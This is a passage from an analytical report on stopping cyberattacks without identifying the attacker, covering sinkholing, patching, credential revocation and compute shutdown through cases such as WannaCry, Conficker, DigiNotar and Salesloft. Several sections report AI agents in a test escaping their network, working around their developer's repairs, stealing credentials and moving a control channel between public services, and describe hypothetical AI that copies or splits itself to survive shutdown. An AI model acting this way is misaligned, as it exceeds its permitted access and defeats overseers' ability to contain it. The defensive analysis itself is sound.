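At the policy level, Bejtlich largely agrees with the object-or-party rule. He accepts that funding work to reduce vulnerabilities is "in some sense" an "attribution free" approach, although he thinks that dealing with a threat comprehensively requires knowing the threat. He goes too far when he lists legislation among the tools that require attribution, because a parliament could require AI companies to monitor their agents without knowing which company's agents carried out an attack.

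His argument is more of a challenge for lower-level responses, such as blocking addresses and revoking credentials. Defenders can do these things without knowing who the attacker is, but they may do them in the wrong order. Suppose an intruder holds five stolen credentials and the defenders have found two. If the intruder usually leaves when noticed, the defenders can cancel those two at once and keep looking. An intruder that fights back might use the other three to create new accounts, so it may be better to find all five and cancel them together. But waiting gives the intruder more time to steal data, so a wrong guess can do harm either way.

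The Hugging Face case supports Bejtlich on this point. In its first disclosure, Hugging Face described agents working from many short-lived sandboxes, with a command-and-control channel that moved itself between public services. Blocking one address would have achieved little, because the agents could soon have switched to another. Blocking a whole public service would have cut off its other users. This made it more urgent to close the flaws and replace the credentials, because those fixes would work wherever the agents connected from.

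But Hugging Face learned this by watching the agents' behaviour, before it knew whose they were. At the lower levels, Bejtlich mostly wants this kind of profile, covering the attacker's tools, habits and reaction to being discovered. A known group's name is useful because it leads defenders to records of earlier attacks, and a label such as APT1 does this even if nobody knows the hackers' real names.

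A new AI agent may have no earlier attacks for defenders to look up, but if they identify the model, they might be able to run a copy and watch how it responds when they take away its access. They cannot do this with a human intruder. Players in RAND's exercise wanted the government to be able to capture and study AI models for similar reasons. The results could still mislead defenders, because a model may behave differently with other tools, instructions or safeguards. In July, nobody outside OpenAI could have run a copy of the main attacker, because it was an unreleased prototype.

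Bejtlich also argues more generally that policymakers need to know who the attacker is whenever they expect others to respond to their actions. Containment can provoke a response too, as OpenAI found when its agents got around its July repairs. This gave OpenAI a reason to study the agents before restarting the test, but not to delay the repairs. The agents at Hugging Face spread within hours, so waiting for a full profile before cutting off their access would have given them time to take more.

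## Can blocking, patching and sinkholing work without a suspect?

Security teams were stopping anonymous attackers long before AI agents existed. They can block traffic that matches a known trace, patch the flaw that lets an attacker in, or redirect the attacker's control channel to a sinkhole. Blocking and sinkholing are less effective against AI agents, but patching works against them as it does against other attackers, provided the patch arrives in time.

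### Blocking and patching

Blocking starts with an indicator of compromise, such as a network address or a file's hash. Someone finds it in logs or by taking the malware apart, checks that it marks malicious activity, and shares it with other defenders, who load it into firewalls, mail filters and other systems that inspect traffic or files. These systems can block a match, raise an alert or just record it. Defenders should remove outdated indicators, because an address that an attacker rented may belong to a legitimate user a few months later.

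None of this requires knowing who the attacker is. Paine (2023), in *Indicators of Compromise*, describes freely available malware used by many attackers, each with their own servers and methods. Blocking the file's hash stops them all, as long as they all run the same file. Defenders can also block Cobalt Strike, a commercial security testing tool that attackers use too, without knowing who is running it. Its control servers answer certain requests in a recognisable way, so defenders can find them and block their addresses. Paine judges from experience with public sector organisations that this disrupts attacks, even though the addresses change often and defenders have to keep updating the list.

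Attackers can change some indicators much more easily than others. A trivial edit gives a file a new hash, moving to a new address or domain takes more effort, and adopting new tools and methods takes the most. The indicators that last longest also cause the most false alarms, because ordinary software may share some of the malware's behaviour, whereas a hash identifies one file. Addresses have also become less precise, because cloud companies reassign them between customers and many people can share one at once.

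Blocking an indicator works even if the defender doesn't know which group used it. Knowing the group can help the defender judge how soon the indicator will change, as Bejtlich would expect.

To patch a flaw, the software's maker changes the code so that the attackers' method no longer works, and publishes the new version. Everyone who runs the software then has to find out which of their machines are affected and install the new version, which they may want to test first in case it breaks something. Once installed, the patch closes the flaw to everybody, but it does not remove an intruder who is already inside. Paine points out that some attackers keep changing their tools and servers but always enter through the same flaw. Patching it across the whole organisation can stop them even if the defenders have no idea what they meant to do next.

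### How a sinkhole works

Much malware finds its control server through a domain name, which lets the attacker move to a new server without changing the malware. Suppose a laptop at the Rotterdam parcel company is infected with such malware. The malware looks up the attacker's domain in the domain name system, the internet's directory of names. Whoever holds the domain sets the address that the lookup returns. Normally that is the attacker, so the laptop connects to the attacker's server for instructions.

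A defender can take control of the domain by registering it, if nobody holds it yet, or by persuading the company that manages it to hand it over. The defender then enters the address of their own server, the sinkhole, in the directory. When the laptop makes the same request as before, it receives the new address and connects to the sinkhole, which records the time and the address the laptop connected from but sends no instructions.

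The defender now knows that an infected machine is behind that address and can warn its owner or internet provider. Thousands of such records indicate roughly how far the malware has spread, but not who wrote it. They may not even identify the infected laptop, because a whole office often shares one address.

The attacker can no longer use the domain to send orders or collect stolen data. But the malware is still on the laptop, and it can keep doing anything that doesn't require orders, or contact the attacker another way.

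### WannaCry had a kill switch

WannaCry began spreading on the morning of Friday, May 12, 2017. It encrypted files on Windows computers, demanded payment to restore them, and copied itself from machine to machine without anyone having to open an email. Hackaday's *Global Cyber Attack Halted* (2017) reports that hospitals across the UK lost vital computer systems and cancelled major operations.

Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher, ran a copy of WannaCry on an isolated test machine. As he recounts in MalwareTech's *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks* (2017), the program tried to contact an unregistered domain, so he registered it. According to TechCentral, this cost him £8.50. Registering domains that malware was trying to reach was part of his job, and he had registered several thousand over the previous year to count the victims and look for ways to stop the infection. Virus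 Bulletin's *The WannaCry kill switch wasn't inserted to make someone a hero* (2017) argues that the practice was so common that somebody was bound to register this domain.

Hutchins did not realise at first that he had stopped the attack. Another analyst asked for his copy of WannaCry and could not get it to do anything. In the early evening an employee looked at the code and told him that registering the domain had set off the encryption, while a researcher at the security firm Proofpoint posted that the registration had prevented it. Hutchins settled the question by running WannaCry twice. Nothing happened while the domain was reachable. After he changed a setting on his test machine so that the connection would fail, the program encrypted his files.

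WannaCry tried to connect to the domain before it did any damage. It exited if the connection succeeded and went ahead if it failed, so the domain worked as a kill switch. The worm's creators might have wanted a way to stop it if it got out of hand, but Hutchins thinks they were trying to hide from analysts. Some test environments answer requests for any domain, even one that does not exist, so malware can detect them by requesting a domain that should give no answer. Once Hutchins had registered the domain, every copy that could reach it exited as though it were in such an environment.

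This worked without anyone needing to know who the authors were or what they had intended. Governments publicly blamed North Korea only months later.

The kill switch did not help machines that WannaCry had already encrypted. It also depended on Hutchins's servers, which came close to their maximum load that afternoon. If the servers had failed, new copies of WannaCry could not have connected to them and would have encrypted files.

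The same thing could happen on any network that blocked the domain, because Hutchins's second test showed that WannaCry ran when it could not connect. A company that treated the domain as an ordinary indicator and added it to its block list would have undone the sinkhole's protection and switched the ransomware back on for its own machines. To choose correctly between blocking and sinkholing, defenders had to know what the code did with the connection, but not who had written it. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped Hutchins make sure that nobody mistook his sinkhole for a criminal server.

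Altered versions were also unaffected. On May 15, Check Point Research's *WannaCry* (2017) reported that the company had registered a different domain, which a new version was checking about once a second. Hutchins warned that the attackers could just as easily remove the check, and he urged people to install Microsoft's patches, which included one for old versions of Windows that Microsoft no longer supported.

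### Conficker and its 50,000 domains a day

Hutchins had to register only one domain, while the defenders fighting Conficker eventually had to deal with tens of thousands a day. Conficker was a worm that appeared on November 21, 2008, and spread through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched about four weeks earlier. It joined infected machines into a botnet, a network of hijacked computers that one party can control. Every day the machines generated a new list of 250 domains and checked them for instructions. Defenders had to take every domain on the list, because the worm's author could calculate it in advance and needed to register only one.

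Researchers worked out the formula and could soon produce the same lists. At first they bought the domains themselves, but CircleID's *The Story of Conficker and Industry Response* (2009) explains that registering 500 domains a day would have cost thousands of dollars a day indefinitely. In early 2009, Microsoft, security firms, academics and the companies that manage domains formed the Conficker Working Group. ICANN, the body that coordinates the domain name system, waived its fees. When the group went public on February 12, it had already registered every domain Conficker would try over the next ten days. It directed the traffic to six sinkhole servers.

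The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a study for the US Department of Homeland Security, reports that in March the working group failed to register two of the domains, which helped the author move more machines to a new version of the worm. Nearly a million eventually switched. From April 1 the new version generated 50,000 domains a day across more than 100 top-level domains, most of them national ones such as India's ".in". The working group had less than three weeks to persuade registries around the world to cooperate. Most did, and on April 1 the group blocked all the domains.

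Each machine tried only 500 of the 50,000 domains. If it picked them at random, an author who controlled one missed domain would have reached about 1% of the machines that day, and an author who controlled 100 would have reached about 63% (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Blocking would therefore still have mostly worked if the group missed a few domains, but not if it missed many.

But the new version could also update without a domain, by passing code directly between infected machines, and the sinkholes could not block this route. A week later the author used it to install a program that sold fake antivirus software. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) reports that close to a million people paid between $50 and $100 for the software.

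The defenders did all this without knowing who wrote Conficker. Its first version checked for a Ukrainian keyboard, which led some researchers to suspect someone in Eastern Europe, while others suspected a state. Microsoft offered $250,000 for information leading to an arrest. When the Rendon study came out in January 2011, nobody had publicly identified the worm's author. Later that year, police in several countries arrested people connected with the fake antivirus scheme.

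The group did have to find out who owned the domains. Conficker's formula sometimes produced the name of a real website, and one day's list included a domain belonging to Southwest Airlines. Millions of infected machines might have overwhelmed the site, so the airline redirected the domain to the group's sinkhole beforehand. In a few cases the group shut down a legitimate site by mistake and had to restore it.

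Group members said their greatest success was keeping the worm's author from controlling the botnet. This was a judgment of their own work, based on interviews with 15 of them. According to the study, the author may also have been frightened off by the publicity or may not have tried very hard. The group regarded cleaning up the infected machines as its greatest failure. A year after the worm appeared, between 5 and 13 million computers still had one of the first two versions. Asghari and colleagues found nearly a million infected machines six years after the sinkholing began, and countries with national clean-up programmes had done no visibly better than others.

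### Why AI agents are harder to block or sinkhole

WannaCry and Conficker had fixed code, so researchers could analyze it and predict what other copies would do. An AI agent gets its next step from a language model, which can respond to a failed connection by trying something else. The agent's software need not contain a condition that makes it stop, and there may be no formula for predicting where it will connect next.

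Sinkholing also requires a domain that defenders can take over. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran their control channel through ordinary public services. The security software company Elastic lists text-sharing sites, sites that record incoming web requests, and datasets on Hugging Face itself. Legitimate businesses owned these domains, so defenders could not simply register or redirect them. A business could delete the page or account that the agents were using, but somebody would have to find and report it first, and the agents could open another elsewhere.

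Indicators also go out of date quickly because, as Elastic notes, an agent can easily try many variations of an attack. Human attackers adapt too. Four days after the Conficker Working Group announced itself, a version of Conficker appeared that could update without contacting a particular domain. Somebody had to write that version, whereas OpenAI's agents had a new message board the day after their test restarted, with no human help. Ordinary malware is starting to gain this ability. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, mentions two malware families that query language models while they run to evade detection.

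Paine ranks tools and methods as the most durable indicators because replacing them takes an attacker so much work. If an agent can write a new tool in minutes, a tool may not last much longer as an indicator than a hash, which could change which indicators are worth collecting.

Elastic and Kutscher both recommend watching for suspicious behaviour instead. An agent can change its address and rewrite its code, but it still has to read a password to steal it. Elastic suggests, for example, raising an alert when a program that normally processes datasets starts running system commands, or when a process collects credentials. Elastic and Kutscher's company both sell security products or services. Elastic demonstrated one of its products by replaying the July intrusion with mock data, which is an easier test than a live attack. Legitimate programs also read credentials and run commands, so such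 an alert may justify a closer look but not an automatic block.

Defenders could also try to cut an agent off from its language model. If a vendor hosts the model, the agent's software can do little without that connection. But developers and approved agents connect to the same vendors, and Elastic advises against treating such traffic alone as a sign of attack.

### Can defenders patch fast enough?

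An agent cannot get around a patch by changing its address or control channel, but it can look for another flaw. According to Elastic, the agents at Hugging Face first tried to reach the company's cloud systems through a remote address, which failed because the software accepted only addresses on an approved list. They then turned to the flaws that let them in. The list blocked the first attempt without anyone knowing who was behind it, although it protected only one of the possible ways in.

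Patches also have to be installed before attackers exploit the flaws they fix. Several companies have measured this timing. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives Google's figures. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) counts from the day a flaw appears in the public catalogue of software flaws. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Enabled Adversaries Compress Time-to-Exploit Following Vulnerability Disclosure* (2026) reports results from the security firm Rapid7, which measures how long a flaw takes to reach the US government's list of flaws that attackers are known to exploit. SecurityWeek (2026) gives figures from the telecoms company Verizon on how fast organisations install patches.

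| What was measured | By whom | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Average time from patch to first exploitation | Google | 63 days in 2018, −1 day in 2024, about −7 days in 2025 |
| Share of exploited flaws that attackers were using by the day of publication | VulnCheck | 23.6% in 2024, 29% in 2025, 23.4% in the first half of 2026 |
| Median time from publication to known exploitation | VulnCheck | 120 days in 2025, 80 days in the first half of 2026 |
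| Median time from publication to the US government's list | Rapid7 | Fell from 8.5 days to 5 days in 2025 |
| Median time to patch a flaw fully | Verizon | Rose from 32 days to 43 days in 2025 |
| Share of flaws on the US government's list that organisations fully patched | Verizon | 38% in 2024, 26% in 2025 |

These measures cover different sets of flaws and start counting at different moments, so the rows can't be compared directly. An average of minus seven days means that exploitation began, on average, a week before a patch existed, though a few flaws exploited very early can pull an average down a long way. Prompt patching could not have helped during that week. Patching looks more useful in VulnCheck's counts. Of the 495 flaws for which VulnCheck first found evidence of exploitation in the first half of 2026, 304 had been public for more than a month when it found that evidence. Organisations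 that patched within a month could have closed many of these in time, although attackers may have been using some of them before anyone noticed.

Many organisations are slower than that. Verizon found that the typical organisation had 50% more flaws from the government's list to fix than a year earlier. Information Security Buzz (2026) reports that attackers got in through a software flaw in 31% of the breaches Verizon studied and with stolen credentials, which had always been the most common route until then, in 13%. According to CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* (2026), Verizon's researchers blame the patching backlog more than AI, though they expect new models to worsen the problem. Kutscher likewise attributes most intrusions in 2025 to ordinary human and organisational failures.

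The 2025 figures therefore mainly describe attacks in which AI was not the decisive factor. AI could help attackers find flaws and write exploit code faster, but software makers can use it to find the same flaws first. VulnCheck thinks defenders are benefiting more so far. Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* reports VulnCheck's finding that attackers had used only about 1% of the flaws that AI discovered. VulnCheck's data end in June 2026, just before the intrusion at Hugging Face.

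OpenAI's agents escaped from their test network through a previously unknown flaw, so there was no patch to install. Even without a suspect, defenders in that position can switch off the vulnerable function or disconnect the machine until a patch is ready.

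## Does revoking credentials and certificates require knowing who stole them?

A defender can revoke a stolen credential without knowing who stole it, because revocation makes the password, token, key or certificate invalid for everyone who holds it. The defender does need to know which credential to cancel, who can cancel it, and who else relies on it. Revocation is the remedy when an intruder logs in with a stolen password, since the software is working as it should and a patch would not stop them.

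The most common reason to revoke a certificate is that its rightful user is no longer the only person with the matching secret key (Prins, 2011, *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach*). The owner should also revoke a key that has gone missing, even if it turns out that nobody stole it.

### How each kind of credential stops working

A service usually checks a password only at login. It then gives the browser a session token that keeps the user logged in, so a thief who is already logged in may stay logged in after the owner changes the password. Prins warned of this after an attacker intercepted Gmail traffic in Iran. The attacker could have copied login cookies, which are session tokens stored by the browser that stay valid for some time. Prins advised users to log out and back in, and preferably to change their passwords too.

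An API key is a string that a program uses to identify itself to an online service, and the service can normally disable the key centrally. A signing key, which is a secret number that produces digital signatures, is harder to cancel because other computers can check those signatures without contacting the key's owner. A certificate is a signed file stating that a particular key belongs to a particular website or company. Companies called certificate authorities issue certificates, and each browser has a built-in list of the authorities it accepts.

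| Credential | How to cancel it | How long the old one may go on working |
|---|---|---|
| Password | The service replaces it | New logins fail at once, but open sessions may continue |
| Session token | The service ends the session | Until it expires, if the service has no way to end it early |
| API key | The service disables it | Usually not long, once the service's servers have the update |
| Signing key | Everyone who checks its signatures stops accepting it | Until the last of them updates, and old signatures may still count |
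| Certificate | The issuer lists it as revoked, or software makers block it | Until it expires, on devices that do not check |

In practice, revoked certificates often kept working. A browser can check with the issuer whether a certificate is still valid, but *Operation Black Tulip*, a paper by the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, points out that browsers often skipped this check or gave no clear warning when it failed.

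Defenders can revoke a credential only once they suspect that someone has taken it. A credential that expires by itself partly protects them even when nobody notices the theft. Suppose the parcel company in Rotterdam uses login tokens that last an hour. A thief who copies one at a random moment can use it for 30 minutes on average, compared with 45 days for a key that lasts 90 days. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) recommends session time limits for this reason.

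Expiry helps only if the thief cannot get a new credential. Many services issue a short-lived access token together with a longer-lived refresh token, which a program exchanges for a new access token whenever the old one expires. A thief with the refresh token can do the same. Short lifetimes also mean that legitimate programs soon lose access if the renewal system breaks down.

### Stuxnet's stolen certificates

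Windows uses signatures to check which company produced a driver, a piece of software that operates hardware. Stuxnet's drivers had valid signatures from Realtek, a Taiwanese hardware company, because the attackers had obtained its signing key. VeriSign, which had issued Realtek's certificate, revoked it on July 16, 2010, according to the security firm PKI Solutions. Softpedia's *New Stuxnet Related Malware Signed Using Certificate from JMicron* reports that Realtek consented to this, and that the next day the security company ESET found another driver, signed with a certificate belonging to JMicron, a second Taiwanese company. ESET's *A few facts about Win32/Stuxnet CVE-2010-2568* (2010) records that VeriSign had revoked JMicron's certificate by July 22. It would otherwise have remained valid until July 2012, according to F-Secure.

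Nobody had publicly attributed Stuxnet at this point. Securelist's *Stuxnet signed certificates frequently asked questions* noted that both companies had offices in the same science park, which might indicate an insider, but also suggested that malware could have stolen the keys. To revoke the certificates, VeriSign only had to know whose they were and that someone had misused them, not which theory was right.

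The theories about how the keys were stolen mattered more for protecting the new certificates that both companies received. An insider who had copied the old keys might be able to copy the new ones too. If malicious software was responsible, the companies could find and remove it before installing the replacements. A defender can therefore revoke a credential without knowing how it was stolen, but protecting the next one requires at least a good idea of how the theft happened. Working that out is a task for technical attribution, and knowing the thief's name may not help.

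The revocation did little against Stuxnet itself. According to Securelist, the attackers could no longer sign new malware with these certificates, but Windows would still load the drivers they had already signed, without any warning. Realtek's and JMicron's genuine drivers kept working for the same reason, so lawful users suffered little disruption. The revocation also came late. eWeek's *Malware Stealing Digital Certificates Raises Security Concerns* notes that Realtek's certificate had already expired in June, and that researchers believed Stuxnet had been circulating for more than a year.

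### DigiNotar could not list the fakes

DigiNotar was a Dutch certificate authority that browsers around the world accepted. *Black Tulip*, the security firm Fox-IT's final report on the case (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), found that an intruder took over all eight of the servers that managed its certificates in the summer of 2011. Anyone in control of the servers could use whichever signing keys were active, so the intruder did not have to copy them. Revoking individual certificates cannot stop an attacker in that position, because the attacker can issue more.

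DigiNotar noticed on July 19 that somebody had issued 128 fake certificates, and revoked them the same day. It revoked another 129 on July 21 and 75 more on July 27. Investigators later found traces of the intruder from as late as July 24, so the first two batches did not end the intruder's access. By the end of July DigiNotar believed it had contained the break-in, but it had revoked only 332 of the 531 fake certificates that investigators eventually identified.

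One certificate it missed was for Google's websites. An attacker who had this certificate and could redirect someone's internet traffic could impersonate Gmail without most browsers showing a warning. Use of the certificate rose sharply on August 4 and continued until August 29, when DigiNotar revoked it after an Iranian user reported a browser warning on a Google forum. Hoogstraaten and colleagues counted 298,140 affected internet addresses, 95% of them in Iran. The number of people affected could be higher or lower, because some people share an address and others use several.

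DigiNotar had no record of this certificate's serial number, so it could not have found the fake by searching its own records. Its system for answering browsers' queries replied "good" unless a number was on the list of revoked certificates, so it also approved certificates that DigiNotar did not know existed. From September 1, the system replied "revoked" to any number missing from DigiNotar's records. This cancelled fakes that nobody had found yet, at least for browsers that checked.

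But a fake might also have had the same serial number as a genuine certificate. Hoogstraaten and colleagues could not rule this out, and the intruder had tampered with the logs, so a clean log did not prove that a server had issued no fakes. They concluded that nobody could rely on any certificate from the affected authorities. All of those certificates had to be withdrawn, and software makers had to remove DigiNotar from their lists of accepted issuers.

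Browser makers had already begun to do this. In *DigiNotar Removal Follow Up* (2011), Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, gives three reasons for its decision: DigiNotar had kept quiet about the break-in for weeks, nobody knew how many fake certificates existed, and people were already encountering them. None of these reasons depends on who the attacker was. Mozilla's treatment of Comodo, a larger certificate authority that had suffered a similar break-in in March, supports this. Fox-IT found the same signature text, left by the intruder, in both cases, which suggests the same attacker. Yet Mozilla blocked only particular Comodo certificates, because Comodo had detected and contained the problem and reported it immediately.

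Comodo's size may also have helped it. It had about a quarter of the world market for website certificates, and ENISA suggests that authorities this large might be too large to fail, though Mozilla did not give this as a reason. If a large authority could not list its fake certificates, browser makers would have to choose between leaving users exposed and cutting off a large part of the web.

Removing DigiNotar from the lists was not enough either, because other authorities had vouched for some of its certificates, a practice called cross-signing. Browsers could still accept those certificates through the other authorities. Mozilla's *Additional protection against fraudulent DigiNotar certificates* (2011) describes a second update, on September 6, that made Firefox explicitly reject DigiNotar. Microsoft's *More on DigiNotar Certificates, and September Bulletins* (2011) announced a block on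 six more cross-signed certificates.

### The Dutch government asked for more time

DigiNotar had issued 57,956 certificates in the Netherlands, according to the trade magazine CIO, or more than a hundred for every known fake. The Dutch government used DigiNotar certificates for its services. The government at first assured Mozilla that its certificates came from a separate, unaffected part of the company, and Mozilla exempted them. Within days, an audit led the government to withdraw that assurance, and Mozilla ended the exemption.

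The Dutch government withdrew its own trust in DigiNotar on the night of September 2. *Informatie- en communicatietechnologie (ICT)* (2011), its letter to parliament dated September 5, shows that it was still investigating who was behind the break-in. The ministers worried more about automated connections between computers than about websites, because those connections might fail, whereas a person who sees a browser warning can telephone or write a letter. CIO gives the example of the vehicle registration authority, which exchanged data with the police, insurers and other organisations. They all had to switch to new certificates at the same moment or lose the connection.

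Microsoft therefore agreed to delay its update in the Netherlands for a week. Forstrom (2011), in *More on Microsoft's response to the DigiNotar compromise*, explains that the Dutch government had explicitly requested the delay, and that Dutch customers could still install the update by hand. Many Dutch computers kept accepting suspect certificates in the meantime. The government had no evidence that anyone had used the fake certificates against people in the Netherlands, and almost all the known victims were in Iran. Knowing whom the attacker was spying on made the delay easier to defend, although the stated reason was to avoid disruption.

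The Los Angeles Times' *Cyber-attack in Europe highlights Internet risks* (2011) reports that the justice minister recommended pen, paper and fax as the only secure way to reach the government. The Dutch government's September 16 letter, its second under the same title, described the actual disruption as limited. Online services failed in a few municipalities, lawyers went back to exchanging paper with the courts, and new on-board computers for taxis would arrive about six months late. The extra week may have prevented worse disruption, but some organisations still were not ready and blocked the update themselves.

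DigiNotar went bankrupt on September 20, according to *Beslissing op bezwaar beeindiging registratie Diginotar*, a decision by OPTA, the Dutch telecoms regulator. The Dutch state later claimed €8.7 million from the company for new certificates and other costs, according to Computable, but there was no money to pay it. The official handling the bankruptcy argued that the regulator had ended DigiNotar's registration too hastily and had given too little consideration to the company and its customers. A Dutch court, Rechtbank Rotterdam (2013), upheld the regulator's decision, ruling that a company could have time to put things right only if there was no doubt about the reliability of its certificates.

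### Salesloft cancelled every token

In August 2025 the software company Salesloft had to cancel access for all customers of its Drift tool at once. Drift connected to customers' accounts on other services, chiefly Salesforce, where many businesses keep their customer records. Each connection used a token, and from August 8 to at least August 18, a thief used stolen tokens to copy data from many companies' Salesforce accounts. CPO Magazine's *Hackers Steal OAuth Tokens via Salesloft Drift Integrations* puts the number of affected customers at up to 700.

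On August 20, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked every active Drift token for Salesforce, including refresh tokens. Google's investigators knew the thief only as UNC6395, a tracking label for activity they had not linked to a known group. Revoking every token also meant Salesloft did not have to work out which ones the thief held.

By then the thief had already copied the data it wanted. The website Salesforce Ben reports that copying the text of customer support cases from one victim, the internet company Cloudflare, took just over three minutes. Even a one-hour token could have allowed that. Larsen and colleagues found that the thief then searched the stolen data for more credentials, such as passwords and keys to cloud services. Revoking the Drift tokens did not disable those credentials.

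Cloudflare learned of the theft three days after the mass revocation. It then searched the stolen data, found 104 of its own API tokens, and replaced them all, although it had seen no suspicious use of them. It also urged its customers to replace any credential they had ever sent to its support staff. Each company had to do its own search because normally only the issuer of a credential can cancel it.

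Salesloft's first list was also too short, because the company believed that only customers with a Salesforce connection were at risk. On August 28, investigators confirmed that the thief had also stolen tokens for Drift's email connection and had used them on August 9 to read email in a very small number of accounts. Google revoked those tokens and advised customers to treat every token connected to Drift as stolen.

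Revoking the tokens cut off many legitimate users. SecurityWeek reports that the connection between Salesforce and Salesloft did not resume until September 7, 18 days after the revocation. Some of that delay was probably unavoidable. The thief had entered Salesloft's account on the code-hosting site GitHub between March and June and then taken the tokens from Drift's cloud systems, so new tokens would have been no safer if the thief could still reach those systems. Salesloft had still not explained how the thief got into the GitHub account when service resumed, according to CyberScoop.

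### Cancelling an AI agent's own key

Defenders can cancel credentials stolen by an AI agent just as they would cancel those stolen by a human intruder. Hugging Face did this in July 2026 without knowing which model it was facing. The agent may also have its own API key, which its software uses to access a vendor's language model. Cancelling that key may stop the agent everywhere, whereas cancelling a stolen credential protects the systems it gave access to.

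In the Rotterdam example, cancelling the warehouse clerk's password stopped the copying, but the agent could still have attacked another company with another password. If the vendor in California had cancelled the Toronto marketing agency's key, the agent would have lost access to its model, and so would every other program the agency ran with that key. To cancel it, the vendor would only have needed to find the right key among all its customers' keys.

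Canceling the key an agent uses to reach a vendor's model stops the agent only if it depends on that key. Its software might hold a second key, perhaps a stolen one, or be able to switch to another vendor. If the agent uses an open-weight model on hardware that its operator controls, there is no vendor and no key to cancel. Programs that the agent has already installed on other machines may also keep running without the model, as Stuxnet's signed drivers kept loading after VeriSign revoked the certificates.

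The key may also belong to a bystander. An agent that steals a hospital's API key can run at the hospital's expense, and cancelling the key would interrupt the hospital's own work. The vendor might still decide to cancel it, but should be ready to issue a new one quickly. Before receiving the new key, the hospital should make sure the agent can't read it.

A victim can cancel stolen credentials for its own systems immediately, even if it does not know which vendor to call. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI was running the agents itself, so there was no outside customer's key to cancel.

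## Can compute be shut down without knowing whose AI is running on it?

Cancelling an agent's key has no effect if its model runs on hardware that needs no key. Somebody then has to shut down the processors and memory that run the model, known as the compute. They can do this without knowing who owns the AI, but they have to know where it is running, and somebody has to be able to switch off the hardware there.

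According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a shutdown requires people to identify the dangerous activity in time, trace it to components they can reach, and interrupt it without creating a greater hazard. Knowing whose AI it is may help with the tracing, but it is not one of the conditions.

Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, had two language models classify about 1,400 incidents of AI harm and kept 1,213. In roughly 80% of those, the models found that nobody had stopped the system. Where a stop had been possible, people mostly lacked a technical means of stopping AI agents, while for harms such as false information they mostly lacked the legal authority. The 80% may be too high, since accounts of an incident can leave out a quiet shutdown.

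Who can stop an AI depends on where its model runs. The table compares four situations, with entries inferred from how such services usually work.

| Where the model runs | Who can see it | Who can stop it | What else stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| On its developer's servers | The developer | The developer | Anything from one session to every customer's access |
| On rented cloud machines | The cloud company, which sees the account and the machines but often not the model | The cloud company or its customer | The customer's other work |
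| On hijacked machines | The owners, if they look, and internet providers, which see some of the traffic | Each owner, for their own machines | Whatever the owners use the machines for |
| In several countries | Many companies and authorities, each of which sees a part | Each of them, within its own reach | Services in every country that takes part |

### A model on its developer's servers

When a model exists only on its developer's servers, customers' programs usually reach it through an API, an interface that accepts requests over the internet. The developer can always stop such a model, but it may have trouble stopping only the activity that needs to be stopped. It can end one session, close one customer's account or withdraw the model altogether, which requires the least information but affects the most people.

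In June 2026, Anthropic withdrew two of its Claude models, although neither had gone rogue. As Perez recounts, the US government ordered the company on June 12 to bar foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it cut off everyone. It restored access in stages and brought Fable 5 back worldwide on July 1. The government knew which company and models it was dealing with, but the shutdown still affected people the order did not target, including the cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers who had been using Mythos 5.

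The government had acted because somebody had demonstrated a way round the models' safeguards. According to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*, every model Anthropic tested could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but some of the officials involved later found the document behind the alarm misleading for a similar reason, according to a New York Times report cited in the International Association of Privacy Professionals' *The Anthropic episode*. If they were right, an attacker could have switched to another company's model. The German Marshall Fund concludes that cyber-defenders and essential services also need alternatives they can switch to.

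### A copy on rented machines

A cloud company can disconnect a machine without knowing what is on it. In the Rotterdam example, the marketing agency's software ran in Virginia and its model ran at a vendor in California. Suppose the agency had instead downloaded the Paris laboratory's open-weight model and run that in Virginia too. The cloud company might not know that its customer was running an AI, since it does not normally read customers' work. It could still disconnect the machine, even if the account were under a false name, because it finds the machine through its own records.

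The company does need a precise trace from the victim. Because cloud addresses are reassigned between customers, the staff in Rotterdam would have to report the time of the attack as well as the address. If the agency had released that address an hour earlier, a technician who relied on the address alone would switch off another customer's machine.

Stopping one machine may not be enough, because many customers use software that automatically starts a replacement when a machine fails. The cloud company might have to suspend the whole account, which would also stop the agency's ordinary work. Turning a machine off erases its working memory, which may contain evidence of what the agent was doing. Disconnecting it from the network instead preserves the memory but leaves the model running in isolation.

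The law offers little guidance on such choices. Perez examined forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam. Only seven had binding requirements about stopping a system, and none fully specified how to coordinate an interruption, what to preserve, or when the system may restart.

### A copy on hijacked machines

The owner of a hijacked machine can unplug it, but may not know that anything is wrong. Unplugging it may also have little effect on the AI. A large model needs more processing power than most office computers have, so a hijacked machine is likely to run only the agent's software or pass on its traffic while the model runs elsewhere. The dentist's server in Lyon was only passing on requests. If the dentist had unplugged it, the practice would have lost its server, and the agent could have looked for another.

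A shutdown therefore still depends on technical attribution, even if nobody is trying to find out who is to blame. Defenders have to work back from the machine they can see to the one running the model. In the Hugging Face attack, that trail led to OpenAI.

The task would be harder if the model itself had spread across hijacked machines. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) imagines a swarm of fairly simple agents that copy themselves across cloud systems and personal devices, and are hard to remove because there are so many. He also imagines an AI that splits its weights between people's devices and leaves behind a small program that monitors the news and restarts the AI when it finds reports that the authorities are relaxing their emergency measures. He concedes that a model split this way might run extremely slowly. Both scenarios are hypothetical, but Conficker,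 a much simpler program, outlasted years of clean-up efforts.

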